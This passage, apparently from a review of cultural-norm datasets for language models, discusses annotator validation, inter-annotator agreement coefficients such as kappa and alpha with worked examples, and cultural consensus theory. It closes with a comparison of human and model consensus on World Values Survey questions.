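They kept 3,272 pairs (39%), which cover 1,140 norms. After they removed careless work, 21,743 judgments remained. That is an average of 2.6 per candidate pair, so some pairs must have had fewer than the planned three.

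Majority agreement is a lenient condition. If three people chose among the three labels at random, both pictures would get a majority label 60% of the time (7/9 × 7/9). The annotators were probably not guessing, because they had to label at least four of five practice pairs correctly to take part. But the researchers had decided which answers were correct, so this test may also have excluded people who knew the culture and disagreed with the researchers.

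The most useful result is that annotators labelled one picture appropriate and the other inappropriate in 14.6% of the retained pairs (about 480), even though GPT-4o had designed every pair to include a neutral picture. In these pairs, a change that was meant to make no difference mattered to people from the country. An editor who saw only the written norm would have had no reason to notice this.

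### Clear examples of rare behaviour

A story can make a norm easy to understand and apply without giving evidence of how common it is. Annotators would understand a story about a guest who takes off his shoes equally well whether 95% of guests did so or 5%. NormViz has the same limit, because its annotators judged whether behaviour was appropriate, not how often they had seen it.

Only 7.2% of the NormViz pairs use pictures found on the web, and Yerukola and colleagues think this reflects how rarely the norms appear in real images. The behaviour itself could be common but rarely pictured, because people photograph weddings more often than ordinary visits, and few would publish a picture of a guest breaking a rule.

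Films have the opposite bias, since writers choose events unusual enough to hold an audience's attention. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. One rule they showed Iranian raters was "It is admirable to face criminals alone", which may be a sincere judgment about a situation few Iranians ever face. A memorable story can also mislead reviewers, because people tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. Someone who has just read about a family arranging a marriage may overestimate how many families do so.

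If a model writes the example, it can add stereotypes that are absent from the norm. In the film study, raters found GPT-4's rules less stereotypical than the human ones. But when Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate rules as a person from a given country would, some of its answers were more stereotypical than those of real people. Chinese raters moderately agreed that "It is bad to work all of the time", whereas GPT-4, answering as a Chinese person, mostly disagreed. It also predicted that most Iranians would strongly agree that young bachelors should not live alone, although Iranian raters were divided. These are illustrations that Liu and colleagues selected, so they don't show how often GPT-4 makes such errors.

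A model with these assumptions could write a story about greetings in a Chinese office where everyone happily works through the weekend. Reviewers who check whether the greeting fits the norm may accept the rest of the story as background. The example would then clarify the greeting norm but add a doubtful claim about work.

Concrete material can still be useful for training. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) trained models on answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. Adding text from Wikipedia and NormAd made the models' answers for different cultures more distinct. Accurate descriptions would have this effect, but so would stereotypes, which exaggerate differences between cultures.

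Dataset makers could use the same examples to ask how common a reaction is. After judging whether Lin should have taken the job, an annotator could estimate how many of ten grandfathers in the country would object to her decision. The estimate might be badly wrong, as the Saudi men's guesses about one another were, but researchers could check it by surveying grandfathers there.

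## Agreement between annotators and why it often goes unreported

Annotators who read the story about Lin and the job offer would probably disagree about whether she respects her grandfather. Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which people who label the same items independently give the same labels. If two Egyptians gave opposite answers about half the entries on Egypt, the dataset's content would depend on which of them the researchers happened to hire. Some makers of norm datasets don't report agreement, and others report it for such different tasks that their figures can't be ranked against one another.

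### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement:

percent agreement = items with matching labels ÷ all items

This is easy to understand but looks too good when one label dominates. Two people who each approved 96% of norms at random, without reading them, would agree about 92% of the time (0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.04). Kappa coefficients correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

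Kappa is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for anything less. The three common versions differ in how they estimate chance agreement:

| Coefficient | Chance agreement |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa, for two annotators | For each label, multiply the share of items one annotator gave it by the share the other gave it, then add the products |
| Fleiss' kappa, for two or more | For each label, square its share of all the labels given, then add the squares |
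| Free-marginal kappa, for two or more | 1 ÷ the number of labels on offer |

With three or more annotators, observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs who give the same answer on an item, averaged over all items. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing answers, and on a rating scale it can count ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. For a large set of yes-or-no answers with none missing, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa.

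Suppose two annotators judge whether 100 norms are correct. Both accept the same 92, and each rejects four that the other accepts, so percent agreement is 92%. Each annotator accepted 96 norms, so chance agreement under Cohen's formula is 0.9232, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.9232) ÷ (1 − 0.9232), or about −0.04, which is slightly below chance. Free-marginal kappa sets chance agreement at 0.5 because there are two labels, so the same answers score (0.92 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.84, which indicates high agreement.

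The table shows how Cohen's kappa falls as rejections become rarer, although the annotators always split on eight norms, four each way:

| Both accept | Both reject | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Free-marginal kappa | Of the norms one annotator rejects, share the other also rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 46 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 92% |
| 82 | 10 | 92% | 0.67 | 0.84 | 71% |
| 91 | 1 | 92% | 0.16 | 0.84 | 20% |
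| 92 | 0 | 92% | −0.04 | 0.84 | 0% |

The low kappas reflect a real gap in the evidence, although statisticians often describe them as a flaw of the coefficient. In the bottom row, the annotators never rejected the same norm, so there is no evidence that they can recognise a false one. They weren't necessarily guessing, since all 100 norms may have been true and each annotator may have rejected four by mistake. Neither coefficient can distinguish guessing from occasional mistakes, and a reader learns more from the counts of joint acceptances, joint rejections and disagreements.

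### Two figures for one television show

This problem occurs in Varimalla and colleagues' dataset of television norms. Their editors labelled whether a character adhered to or violated a norm. For *The Best Partner*, a Chinese workplace drama, the paper's text gives a free-marginal kappa of 0.95, but a table gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66.

Both figures seem to describe the same labels. The text cites the table as its source and limits agreement to items where the editors had already agreed on the norm and its category. The table doesn't include that condition, so its figure may instead cover every item, including those where the editors had different norms in mind.

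If the labels are the same, skew alone could explain the gap. With two labels, a free-marginal kappa of 0.95 means that pairs of editors agreed 97.5% of the time. At that level of agreement, Fleiss' kappa falls to 0.66 if about 96% of the labels are of one kind. For *Suits*, an American workplace drama with a free-marginal kappa of 0.89 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.76, the same calculation gives about 87%. Varimalla and colleagues don't publish the split for each show, but these percentages are plausible. Adherence makes up 83% of the Chinese half of their final benchmark and 64% of the American half, and they expected comedies to contain more violations than dramas.

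The choice of coefficient also changes which show has the highest agreement. Varimalla and colleagues write that agreement was highest for the workplace drama in both countries. By Fleiss' kappa, this is true of *Suits*, but *The Best Partner* ranks third of the four Chinese shows, behind *Amazing Night* (0.73) and *iPartment* (0.70).

The free-marginal kappa of 0.95 may also be based on few items, but the number is unpublished. Three editors whose pairwise agreement is 97.5% split on about one item in 27. If there were 27 items, one more split would have lowered the kappa to 0.90.

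### What dataset makers report

Few projects ask several people from a country whether a norm is true there. Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) did so in *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* to build CASA, which tests whether AI agents that shop online or answer questions on forums notice when a request breaks a local norm. Three native speakers from each of 17 countries marked statements as correct, incorrect or unsure. One statement was that people in Russia believe a gift of knives severs a relationship. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.86.

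*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) hides cultural mistakes inside ordinary requests, such as a plan that involves throwing away bread in Türkiye, where people consider this disrespectful. Two native speakers for each of ten countries reviewed the material. They agreed on 92.7% to 98.1% of answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a request sounds natural. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly people in the country would react if someone broke the norm. Agreement on that rating was only moderate, with an average weighted kappa of 0.50. This kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two ratings, so 1 against 5 counts 16 times as much as 4 against 5.

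The table sets these figures beside those for datasets described earlier:

| Project | What people judged | Items behind the figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Is this a norm in the country? | Norms left after screening by models and researchers, number unpublished | Alpha 0.86 |
| *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* | Does the norm represent the country? | All 60 norms | At least 90% agreement in each country |
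| Saffari and colleagues | Is the behaviour expected, normal or taboo in Iran? | All 1,699 entries | Fleiss' kappa 0.56 |
| Choi and colleagues | How strongly would people react to a violation? | Items reviewed by two people per country | Weighted kappa 0.50 |
| Liang and colleagues | Is the norm universal or specific? | 100 of 3,323 norms | Cohen's kappa 0.78 |
| Varimalla and colleagues | Does the character follow the norm? | Items where editors agreed on the norm | Fleiss' kappa 0.59–0.76, by show |
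| Rao and colleagues | Do the parts of an entry match one another and the Cultural Atlas? | 300 of 2,633 entries | Fleiss' kappa 0.56 |
| Borah and colleagues | Are the preference and the scenario plausible and clear? | Overlap within 200 scenarios, size unpublished | 96.3% agreement |
| Ziems and colleagues | Is the entry correct? | A sample | No agreement figure; 55% judged correct |
| Li and colleagues | Does the situation match its norm? | 218 of 4,231 situations | Pass rates, such as 74% for American violations |

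The last two results are pass rates, which don't measure agreement. If three raters each approve 80% of entries, they may have rejected the same 20% or entirely different entries.

Only the first four rows concern what people in a country do, approve of or react to, and agreement in those rows ranges from moderate to high. The difference probably comes more from the material than from how careful the annotators were. Qiu and colleagues checked each norm against top Google results before any native speaker saw it, and excluded norms on which people within a country disagree. The remaining norms were mostly well-known beliefs, such as the Chinese taboo on giving clocks. The Iranian annotators had the harder task of separating "expected" from "normal" for everyday behaviour.

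The 90% agreement on personality norms is less impressive than it looks because each country had only ten norms and two annotators, who disagreed about one norm at most. Where both accepted all ten, chance agreement is 1 and the formula for kappa divides by zero, so the researchers report percentages instead.

PACT's agreement figures are based on even less data. Borah and colleagues report 96.3% agreement, a free-marginal kappa of 0.926, and 0.962 on Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that assumes little chance agreement when labels are skewed. They don't say how many scenarios more than one person judged. Nine scenarios would produce exactly these values if annotators compared three answers on each and disagreed once in 27 comparisons (26 ÷ 27 = 96.3%). Eighteen scenarios with two disagreements would also fit. Cohen's kappa for a single disagreement of this kind would be zero.

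NormAd-ETI reports a kappa of 0.56, with pairs of workers giving the same answer 73% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, chance agreement under Fleiss' formula is at least 50%, so 73% agreement would give a kappa of at most 0.46. Some of the five questions must therefore have offered more than two answers. Because NormAd-ETI combines all five questions into a single figure, readers also can't tell whether the workers disagreed about the Cultural Atlas or about the story.

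### Agreement after filtering

Liang and colleagues report that their three annotators were unanimous on 97.4% of the norms in ScopeBench. This figure excludes every norm whose label the annotators voted down, so high unanimity is unsurprising. Three annotators who each approved 99% of labels without reading them would be unanimous on 97% of the remaining norms.

These annotators rejected many labels, so they were not approving everything. But unanimity before filtering could have been anywhere from 75% to 98%, depending on whether they rejected the 1,022 discarded norms by two votes to one or unanimously. Liang and colleagues describe the discarded norms as ambiguous, which suggests split votes. If so, many ambiguous norms should also have been kept by two votes to one, yet only 85 were. Perhaps most of the discarded labels were wrong rather than ambiguous, and all three annotators rejected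 them.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the 97.4% shows only the internal consistency of the norms they kept. They recommend the kappa of 0.78 as the independent estimate because it comes from two people who labelled 100 norms without seeing the existing labels. The sample contained 50 universal and 50 specific norms, so skew doesn't distort the kappa, which corresponds to about 89% agreement. However, this sample also came from the filtered dataset, so it lacked the norms that had caused the most trouble.

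Qiu and colleagues don't say whether they calculated alpha for CASA before or after removing the norms that at least two of the three native speakers marked incorrect. It was almost certainly before. After the removal, no two annotators would have marked the same norm incorrect, so alpha would be zero or negative unless they were often unsure about the same norms. An alpha of 0.86 therefore suggests that annotators tended to reject the same norms, which is what a test of reviewers should show. This result would be more useful alongside the number of norms they rejected. The project cut 1,020 pairs of requests and norms to 618, but models and researchers made some of those cuts, so the totals don't show how many the annotators rejected.

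### Reasons for leaving agreement out

Ziems and colleagues argue that NormBank's task is too creative and subjective for agreement to mean much. This is true of writing entries, because two workers who are asked when it is acceptable to spit at a dentist's office will think of different circumstances, and both may be right. But it isn't true of the outside raters' task, which was to judge whether finished entries were correct. Ziems and colleagues took a majority vote among these raters, so they had the multiple ratings per entry needed to calculate kappa.

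Ziems and colleagues' own example of disagreement also reflects a difference in knowledge more than taste. One annotator, who probably knew a Cambodian New Year ceremony, marked honouring one's ancestors as normal on that day, while another, who didn't know the ceremony, marked it as unexpected. Ziems and colleagues also write that a majority can agree on what people expect in each of NormBank's situations, and an agreement figure would have tested that claim. It would also help to explain the low share of correct entries. Raters who reject the same entries have probably found bad ones, but disagreement about which entries to reject may mean that the raters don't know the customs.

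Editing creates a more practical difficulty because edits have no fixed categories. One editor might write "apologise to a senior colleague at once" and another "say sorry to your boss promptly". The number of matches depends on how similar two wordings must be to count as a match. Varimalla and colleagues don't explain how they compared wordings, so some of the disagreement among their Chinese editors may be stylistic. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording whether each editor kept the norm, reworded it, changed its meaning or deleted it. Any of the coefficients can handle these four categories.

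Many projects have only one expert per culture, so they cannot measure agreement between annotators. The same problem affects checks on automatic scoring. Choi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to judge whether models had identified the cultural mistake, and compared its judgments on 350 answers with those of one person per country. Kappa was 0.75, but without a second person per country, the study cannot show how much of the disagreement came from errors by GPT-5.2. Liang and colleagues had two people label 200 answers. Kappa was 0.78 between the two people and 0.72 between GPT-5.5 and their agreed labels, so the model agreed with the people nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

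If a second expert is unavailable, the first can rate a sample again some weeks later without seeing the earlier answers. If the answers often change, the expert is unreliable and their entries need another reader. An expert who gives the same answers twice may still have unusual views.

Choi and colleagues say they omitted kappa for their yes-or-no questions because the labels were skewed. Both annotators answered yes on more than 90% of items, which the researchers say pushes kappa towards zero despite near-perfect agreement. But skew doesn't always have that effect. At 98.1% agreement, kappa would be about 0.88 if both annotators had rejected the same 8% of items, and −0.01 if they had never rejected the same item. Both cases are consistent with the published figures. The researchers discarded every item that either annotator rejected. This keeps many bad items out of the dataset, but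 it doesn't show whether the annotators recognised the same faults.

Cost is a good reason to check only a sample, as Rao and colleagues did, but not to skip measuring agreement altogether. Projects can spend considerable money on other kinds of quality control. For NormBank, the researchers wrote 75 to 200 words of feedback on each of 2,502 trial submissions, or about 190,000 to 500,000 words in total. Having two people judge a few hundred finished entries would have added little to that work.

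### A design that avoids these problems

Researchers can answer most of these objections by asking new people from the culture to rate the finished entries independently. These raters should have taken no part in writing or editing, and they should not see earlier labels. Differences in style would no longer matter because everyone would judge the same wording. For an entry about removing shoes, they could choose between "true of most people here", "true of some", "false" and "don't know". The last option, like CASA's "unsure", lets people who don't know a custom say so instead of guessing.

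Researchers can deal with skew by mixing false norms into the sample. Customs from a neighbouring country would work better than absurd norms, which would raise agreement without testing annotators' knowledge. Researchers should still report agreement on the real entries separately, since annotators may all recognise the false norms but disagree about the rest.

For one country, two raters might each judge 150 finished entries and 50 false ones. This would take under seven hours in total at a minute per judgment, which is about how long unaided workers needed for each excerpt in the vaccination experiment. At $30 an hour, the median that NormBank's annotators earned, it would cost about $200 per country, or $15,000 for 75 countries. If the raters agreed on 90% of the 150 finished entries, the true agreement rate would probably lie between 85% and 95%, which is precise enough to identify countries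 where the entries need more work.

Publishing the individual votes takes almost no effort and lets readers calculate any agreement coefficient they prefer. Liang and colleagues release all three votes on each norm they kept, and Varimalla and colleagues plan to release every editor's annotations. Votes on discarded entries would be just as useful, because they show what the reviewers could recognise as wrong.

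### Agreeing on the same mistake

All these figures measure reliability, not validity, and people can share a misconception about their own country. In the Saudi survey, 92% of the men underestimated support for women working outside the home. Three men picked at random from that survey would all have guessed too low 78% of the time (0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92), and a researcher could have taken their similar answers as confirmation that they were right.

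PACT's survey suggests that agreement can even rise as knowledge falls. Its respondents agreed more about foreign countries than about their own, which Borah and colleagues connect with earlier research in which people see more variety within their own group and apply simpler ideas to others. A dataset maker who chose annotators for their high agreement could therefore favor people who know only the stereotype.

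Selecting the entries that raters approve carries a similar risk. NormBank's outside raters rated as correct 61% of the norms completed by a version of GPT-3, compared with 55% of those written by people. Ziems and colleagues found that the model's answers tended to be more conventional. Raters can easily confirm a conventional norm and may think a true but unusual one is wrong.

The choice of annotators can also make agreement easier to reach, because people with similar backgrounds are likely to have learned the same customs and clichés. Qiu and colleagues checked that each candidate's surname was common in the culture, to avoid hiring people who only claimed to belong to it. The check may have worked, but it could also have excluded citizens from ethnic minorities, who might have disputed some of the norms.

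Disagreement between annotators is more conclusive than agreement. If a yes-or-no question has one right answer, two annotators who answer differently can't both be right, so a pair who disagree on 10% of such questions must be wrong on at least 5% on average. Their average error rate could be higher, because they could both be wrong on some of the questions they agree on.

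## Estimating correct answers when no answer key exists

Agreement among annotators can't prove that they are right, but it is evidence, and anthropologists have worked out how strong that evidence is. Tennis players mostly give the same answers to questions about tennis, while people who don't know the game guess and disagree. In *Cultural consensus analysis*, Bernard compares this to losing the answer key to a test and recovering it from the answers of those who know most. Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed the idea into cultural consensus theory in *Culture as Consensus* (1986). Their model estimates both the correct answers and how much each person knows from people's answers alone. A dataset maker could apply it to reviewers' true-or-false judgments of norm entries.

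### What agreement implies about knowledge

The model makes three assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer, which is the same for everyone in the group.
- Informants (the people who answer) do so independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make another person's more likely.
- All questions are equally difficult, so an informant has the same chance of knowing each answer.

An informant's competence, D, is the probability that they know the answer to a question. If they don't know it, they guess, and in the basic version they are equally likely to guess "true" or "false". Someone with a competence of 0.7 therefore knows the answers to 70% of true-false questions and guesses half of the rest correctly, for a total of 85%.

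Two informants, i and j, can give the same answer in four ways:

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both know the answer | D_i × D_j |
| Only i knows, and j guesses correctly | D_i × (1 − D_j) ÷ 2 |
| Only j knows, and i guesses correctly | D_j × (1 − D_i) ÷ 2 |
| Neither knows, and both make the same guess | (1 − D_i) × (1 − D_j) ÷ 2 |

Adding these probabilities gives:

match rate = D_iD_j + (1 − D_iD_j) ÷ 2

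which rearranges to:

2 × match rate − 1 = D_iD_j

The left side is the match rate corrected for guessing, which equals free-marginal kappa when there are two labels. Under these assumptions, kappa is the product of the two reviewers' competences. If two equally competent reviewers have a kappa of 0.49, each knows 70% of the answers.

Two informants are not enough to find each person's competence, because a product of 0.72 could come from 0.9 and 0.8 or from 1 and 0.72. A third informant solves the problem. Suppose Amira, Basem and Careem mark the same norm entries:

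| Pair | Match rate | Corrected match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amira and Basem | 86% | 0.72 |
| Amira and Careem | 72.5% | 0.45 |
| Basem and Careem | 70% | 0.40 |

Multiplying Amira's two corrected rates and dividing by the corrected rate for Basem and Careem gives the square of her competence, so her competence is √(0.72 × 0.45 ÷ 0.40) = 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for Basem and 0.5 for Careem. With more than three informants, there are more pairs than unknowns, so researchers look for the competences that best fit all the pairs.

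The next step is to combine the answers. Batchelder and Romney (1988), in *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, give each informant's vote this weight:

weight = ln[(1 + D) ÷ (1 − D)]

The fraction is the odds that the informant is right, which are 19 to 1 for Amira, 9 to 1 for Basem and 3 to 1 for Careem. Adding the logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the odds. If Amira marks an entry true and the two men mark it false, the odds are 27 to 19 that it is false, a probability of 59%. If Careem knew just 30% of the answers, his odds would fall to 1.86 to 1, and Amira's answer would outweigh the two men's combined.

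Romney and colleagues tested the model on a quiz with known answers, which consisted of 40 true-false questions on general knowledge given to 41 students at the University of California, Irvine. Their estimates of each student's competence, made without the answer key, had a correlation of 0.93 with the competence calculated from actual scores. The model also recovered 39 of the 40 answers. It missed the statement that an actor named Burton played Spartacus, which is false but which most of the students believed.

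### How many informants are enough

Romney and colleagues say that as few as four informants can give good results in familiar areas of culture. They deliberately chose two students with high competence and two with low, and those four students' responses were enough to recover 37 of the 40 correct answers on their quiz. All three errors were on questions where the students had split two against two.

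Batchelder and Romney calculated how many informants a true-false questionnaire needs. The table shows the number needed to settle at least 95% of the questions at each level of confidence:

| Confidence required in each answer | Average competence 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 17 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 99% | 23 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 99.9% | 29 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

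Four people are therefore enough if they know about 90% of the answers, but not if they know half. The numbers are also based on a known average competence. In practice, researchers have to estimate it from the same answers, so Batchelder and Romney describe the table as somewhat too optimistic. The table doesn't go below a competence of 0.5 because Romney and colleagues think the assumptions probably fail when informants agree less than that.

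Estimating competence also takes many questions. Batchelder and Romney simulated groups of ten informants answering 50 questions. When every informant had a true competence of 0.5, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.15, so one person could easily score 0.35 and another 0.65 even though they knew the same amount. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* also questions whether differences in competence scores reflect real differences between people. NormAd-ETI would give even less precise estimates because it has only about 35 entries per country.

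### What a review panel can support

Suppose a norm dataset has only one reviewer, whose competence is 0.7, and all the assumptions hold. Each of the reviewer's verdicts then has an 85% chance of being right. But a reader can't tell from the verdicts whether the reviewer's competence is 0.7 or 0.3, so they have to take it on trust.

Three reviewers would all agree on about 62% of entries and be right on 99.5% of those. On the other 38%, they would split two to one, and the majority would be right only 85% of the time, no better than a single reviewer. If a dataset publishes only majority labels, its users can't tell these two groups of entries apart. Three reviewers also provide just enough information to estimate each reviewer's competence, with none left over to test whether the assumptions hold.

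With ten reviewers, at least seven would agree on about 95% of entries, and their verdict would be right on 99.99% of those entries. Ten reviewers also form 45 pairs, more than are needed to estimate each reviewer's competence, so researchers can check whether the pairs' agreement rates are consistent with one another.

These figures depend on reviewers guessing without bias, which is unlikely if most of the entries are plausible. If two people approve 96% of entries without reading them, and so match 92% of the time, the basic model would estimate that each knows 92% of the answers (√0.84).

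Batchelder and Romney offer an alternative that replaces match rates with covariance, a measure of whether two people tend to approve the same entries. Covariance is about zero for people who approve at random. The expected covariance for informants i and j is:

p × (1 − p) × D_iD_j

where p is the share of entries that are true. The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.25 if half the entries are true but only 0.038 if 96% are, so a list of mostly true norms gives a weak signal that chance can easily swamp. Mixing in false norms would help here too, and researchers could also reverse some of the true ones, for example by asking whether Egyptian guests should clear their plates.

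### Why a shared draft breaks the model

The independence assumption fails when reviewers edit the same machine-written draft, because people tend to stay close to a suggested answer. Suppose a model's drafts are right 90% of the time, and each of three reviewers knows half of the answers and accepts the draft for the rest.

Any two reviewers will agree on all the correct drafts and on half of the false ones, either because both spot the error or because both miss it. Their match rate is therefore 95%, which gives an estimated competence of 0.95, almost twice the true figure. When all three approve an entry, the chance that it is false is about one in 55,000 according to the model, but is actually one in 73. A majority would approve half of the false drafts, so 5% of all the entries would be wrong after review.

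Reviewers can lose independence even when they don't work from a draft. The three annotators who checked the Chinese-American norm pairs reviewed them together, so their consensus counts as one judgement in this model, however well informed. Reviewers who learned a custom from the same guidebook also share its mistakes, even if they never meet.

Adding reviewers would not correct a mistake they share. The model got the Spartacus question wrong even with quiz answers from all 41 students. The 92% of Saudi men who underestimated support for women working would cause the same kind of error. Romney and colleagues acknowledge that the model performs poorly when people "know" wrong answers.

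One possible remedy is to ask reviewers how they expect others to answer. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) takes this approach and compares it with several others, including cultural consensus models. A simple version chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Students who knew that Burton did not play Spartacus might also have expected most others to get it wrong. If "false" then received more votes than the group predicted, this version would choose it even though most students answered "true". The method also works on a single question, whereas cultural consensus models need many.

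Unequal difficulty is a milder problem. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that the model tolerates fairly large differences in difficulty, but they warn against relying too much on its estimate of the answer to any one question. This matters for norm datasets because users often need to know whether a particular entry is true. Batchelder and Romney propose a version of the model that gives each question its own difficulty, which adds a quantity to estimate for every entry.

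### Testing for a single answer key

The model can't produce a meaningful answer key for India if reviewers from Punjab and Tamil Nadu follow different customs. Romney and colleagues check for this problem by applying factor analysis to the table of corrected match rates between all pairs of informants. Factor analysis breaks the table down into a few underlying patterns called factors. If everyone shares one key, a single factor should explain most of the table, and every informant should have a positive score on it. A common rule is that the first factor should be at least three times as large as the second.

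Romney and colleagues applied this test to two sets of beliefs about 27 diseases in a Guatemalan town. When 24 people said which diseases were contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second only 8%. Average competence was 0.82, and the model classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence. When 23 people said which diseases needed "hot" or "cold" remedies, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative scores. They concluded that these people did not share a coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold remedies, although many writers had treated the distinction as a standard part of Latin American culture.

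A failed test doesn't show whether people follow several answer keys or none. Romney and colleagues repeated the hot-cold analysis with only the 12 people who had positive scores, in case they formed a separate group, but those 12 didn't share a key either. Later models sort informants into groups and estimate a separate key for each. *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) presents one for answers on a continuous scale, and *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) presents one for ordered categories, such as ratings from 1 to 5. *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups* (Anders, Alario and Batchelder) describes software for this kind of analysis.

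The continuous version assigns each person to exactly one group. That may be wrong for someone who grew up in Chennai, now lives in Delhi, and might follow one city's customs at home and the other's at work. Finding groups also takes far more people than most norm projects recruit.

The standard models also treat each question separately, so they can't predict the answer to a new one. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) addresses this by combining a model of several groups with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent the meaning of words or pictures. The combined model can predict each group's consensus on items that nobody has rated. Gürkan and Suchow tested it on judgements of risk, healthy food, leadership, faces and humour.

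A dataset maker could use the same method to estimate which unreviewed norms a group would accept. However, "leave a little food" and "leave no food" are similar sentences with opposite meanings, so the dataset maker would need to check the predictions against real reviewers' answers.

### Comparing people with language models

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used cultural consensus theory to compare language models with respondents to the World Values Survey. They chose ten countries according to the probability that two randomly chosen residents belong to different ethnic groups. They called Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands "single-culture" (probabilities of 1% to 17%) and Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States "multi-culture" (49% to 66%).

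Ten language models answered 146 survey questions as someone from each country would. The researchers worded the prompt in six ways, which gave 60 sets of answers per country. For each country and each of 12 topics, they estimated one consensus from the human answers and another from the models' answers. The table shows how often the two consensus answers matched, and how much more of the variance the first factor explained for the models than for people. A positive difference means the models agreed with one another more than people did.

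| Topic | Matching answers, single-culture | Matching answers, multi-culture | Difference in variance explained, single-culture | Difference in variance explained, multi-culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 80% | 100% | 0.176 | 0.167 |
| Corruption | 88% | 80% | 0.121 | 0.228 |
| Social values, norms and stereotypes | 63% | 61% | 0.065 | 0.042 |
| Science and technology | 48% | 36% | 0.150 | 0.202 |
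| Ethical values and norms | 50% | 34% | −0.216 | −0.101 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | 44% | −0.305 | −0.031 |

On religion and corruption, the models mostly gave the same answers as people but varied less. On science and technology, they agreed with one another on answers that often differed from the human consensus. The models' answers were more uniform than people's on eight of the 12 topics in the single-culture countries and on ten in the multi-culture ones. A dataset maker who asked several models to confirm a norm could therefore mistake their agreement for agreement among people.

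The size of this effect is uncertain because the 60 sets of answers were not independent. Each model contributed six of them, and five of the ten models belonged to the Qwen family from Alibaba, a Chinese company. Pothugunta and Lalor analysed each prompt and each model separately, and found that the topic influenced the results more than the wording or the choice of model. But analysing the prompts separately doesn't remove the similarity between related models.

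After correction for testing 12 topics, the difference between the two groups of countries was statistically significant only for happiness and well-being. On this topic, people in the single-culture countries agreed much more than the models did, while in the multi-culture countries there was almost no gap. The paper's listed questions on this topic ask how often a respondent's family had gone without food, medicine, income, shelter or safety in the past year. Such questions have no shared correct answer. If most people in Japan and the Netherlands answer "never", this probably reflects wealth more than a common culture.

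Pothugunta and Lalor also depart from the original theory by ignoring the minus sign when they turn factor scores into competences, so a person who consistently answers against the consensus can appear as competent as one who agrees with it. Romney and colleagues treat negative scores as a warning that the group may not share an answer key.

The consensus answer is a weighted average rounded to the nearest option. If half of a country's respondents chose 1 and half chose 4, the average would be 2.5, which rounds to an answer nobody gave. Pothugunta and Lalor acknowledge that they used this shortcut instead of the formal model for ordered answers.

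### Consensus and practice

An answer key recovered this way records what informants agree on, which may differ from what they do. If ten Egyptians independently say that guests leave a little food, the model will mark the entry true with high confidence, even if nine of the ten finish their food. The key is easier to interpret for questions about approval, because a widely shared view that leaving food is polite is close to the definition of an injunctive norm.

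People's agreement with a shared view sometimes helps predict behaviour. Romney and colleagues cite research on child discipline in which people's agreement with the shared view of appropriate punishment helped predict whether their families used corporal punishment. But this link would have to be tested separately for table manners.

Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, objects more broadly to defining culture as shared knowledge. He asks what share of a population must hold a belief before it counts as cultural, and whether the nature of the belief changes when that share passes 51%, 75% or 90%. He also argues that a single answer can misrepresent a group whose members differ widely.

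Aunger tested the method on interviews with 450 people in the Ituri Forest, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, about which foods they avoided. He repeated the analysis with different groups of informants, different questions and different ways of coding the answers, and the answer keys differed significantly. Keys from random samples of one ethnic group varied almost as much as keys from different ethnic groups. A person's estimated competence also depended on who else was in the sample.

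Aunger acknowledges that some of his choices broke the unwritten rules of consensus analysis, and small samples give varying results in any survey. But the model's confidence levels don't include this variation, because they are calculated on the assumption that everyone shares one answer key, so a norm that scores 99.9% with one panel could fail with another.

The weighting can make this worse for minorities. If nine reviewers from northern India describe one custom and a reviewer from Tamil Nadu describes another, the model will tend to give the Tamil Nadu reviewer a low competence score and discount their answers, because it treats a difference in custom as a lack of knowledge.

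Aunger also notes that people can agree without having learned a shared belief. In one study he cites, Americans classified foods as "hot" or "cold" as consistently as people from a culture with an established system. The Americans had no such system and apparently relied on a food's spiciness or usual serving temperature. Reviewers could similarly agree on an unfamiliar norm because it sounds sensible.

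Aunger would define culture as whatever people learn from one another, and prefers to describe a group by the full range of its members' answers. For a norm dataset, that would mean publishing, alongside any estimated answer, how many reviewers accepted each entry and where the reviewers came from. A user could then see, for example, that nine northern reviewers accepted an "Indian" custom and the only southern reviewer rejected it.

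## Independent surveys of norms as an outside standard

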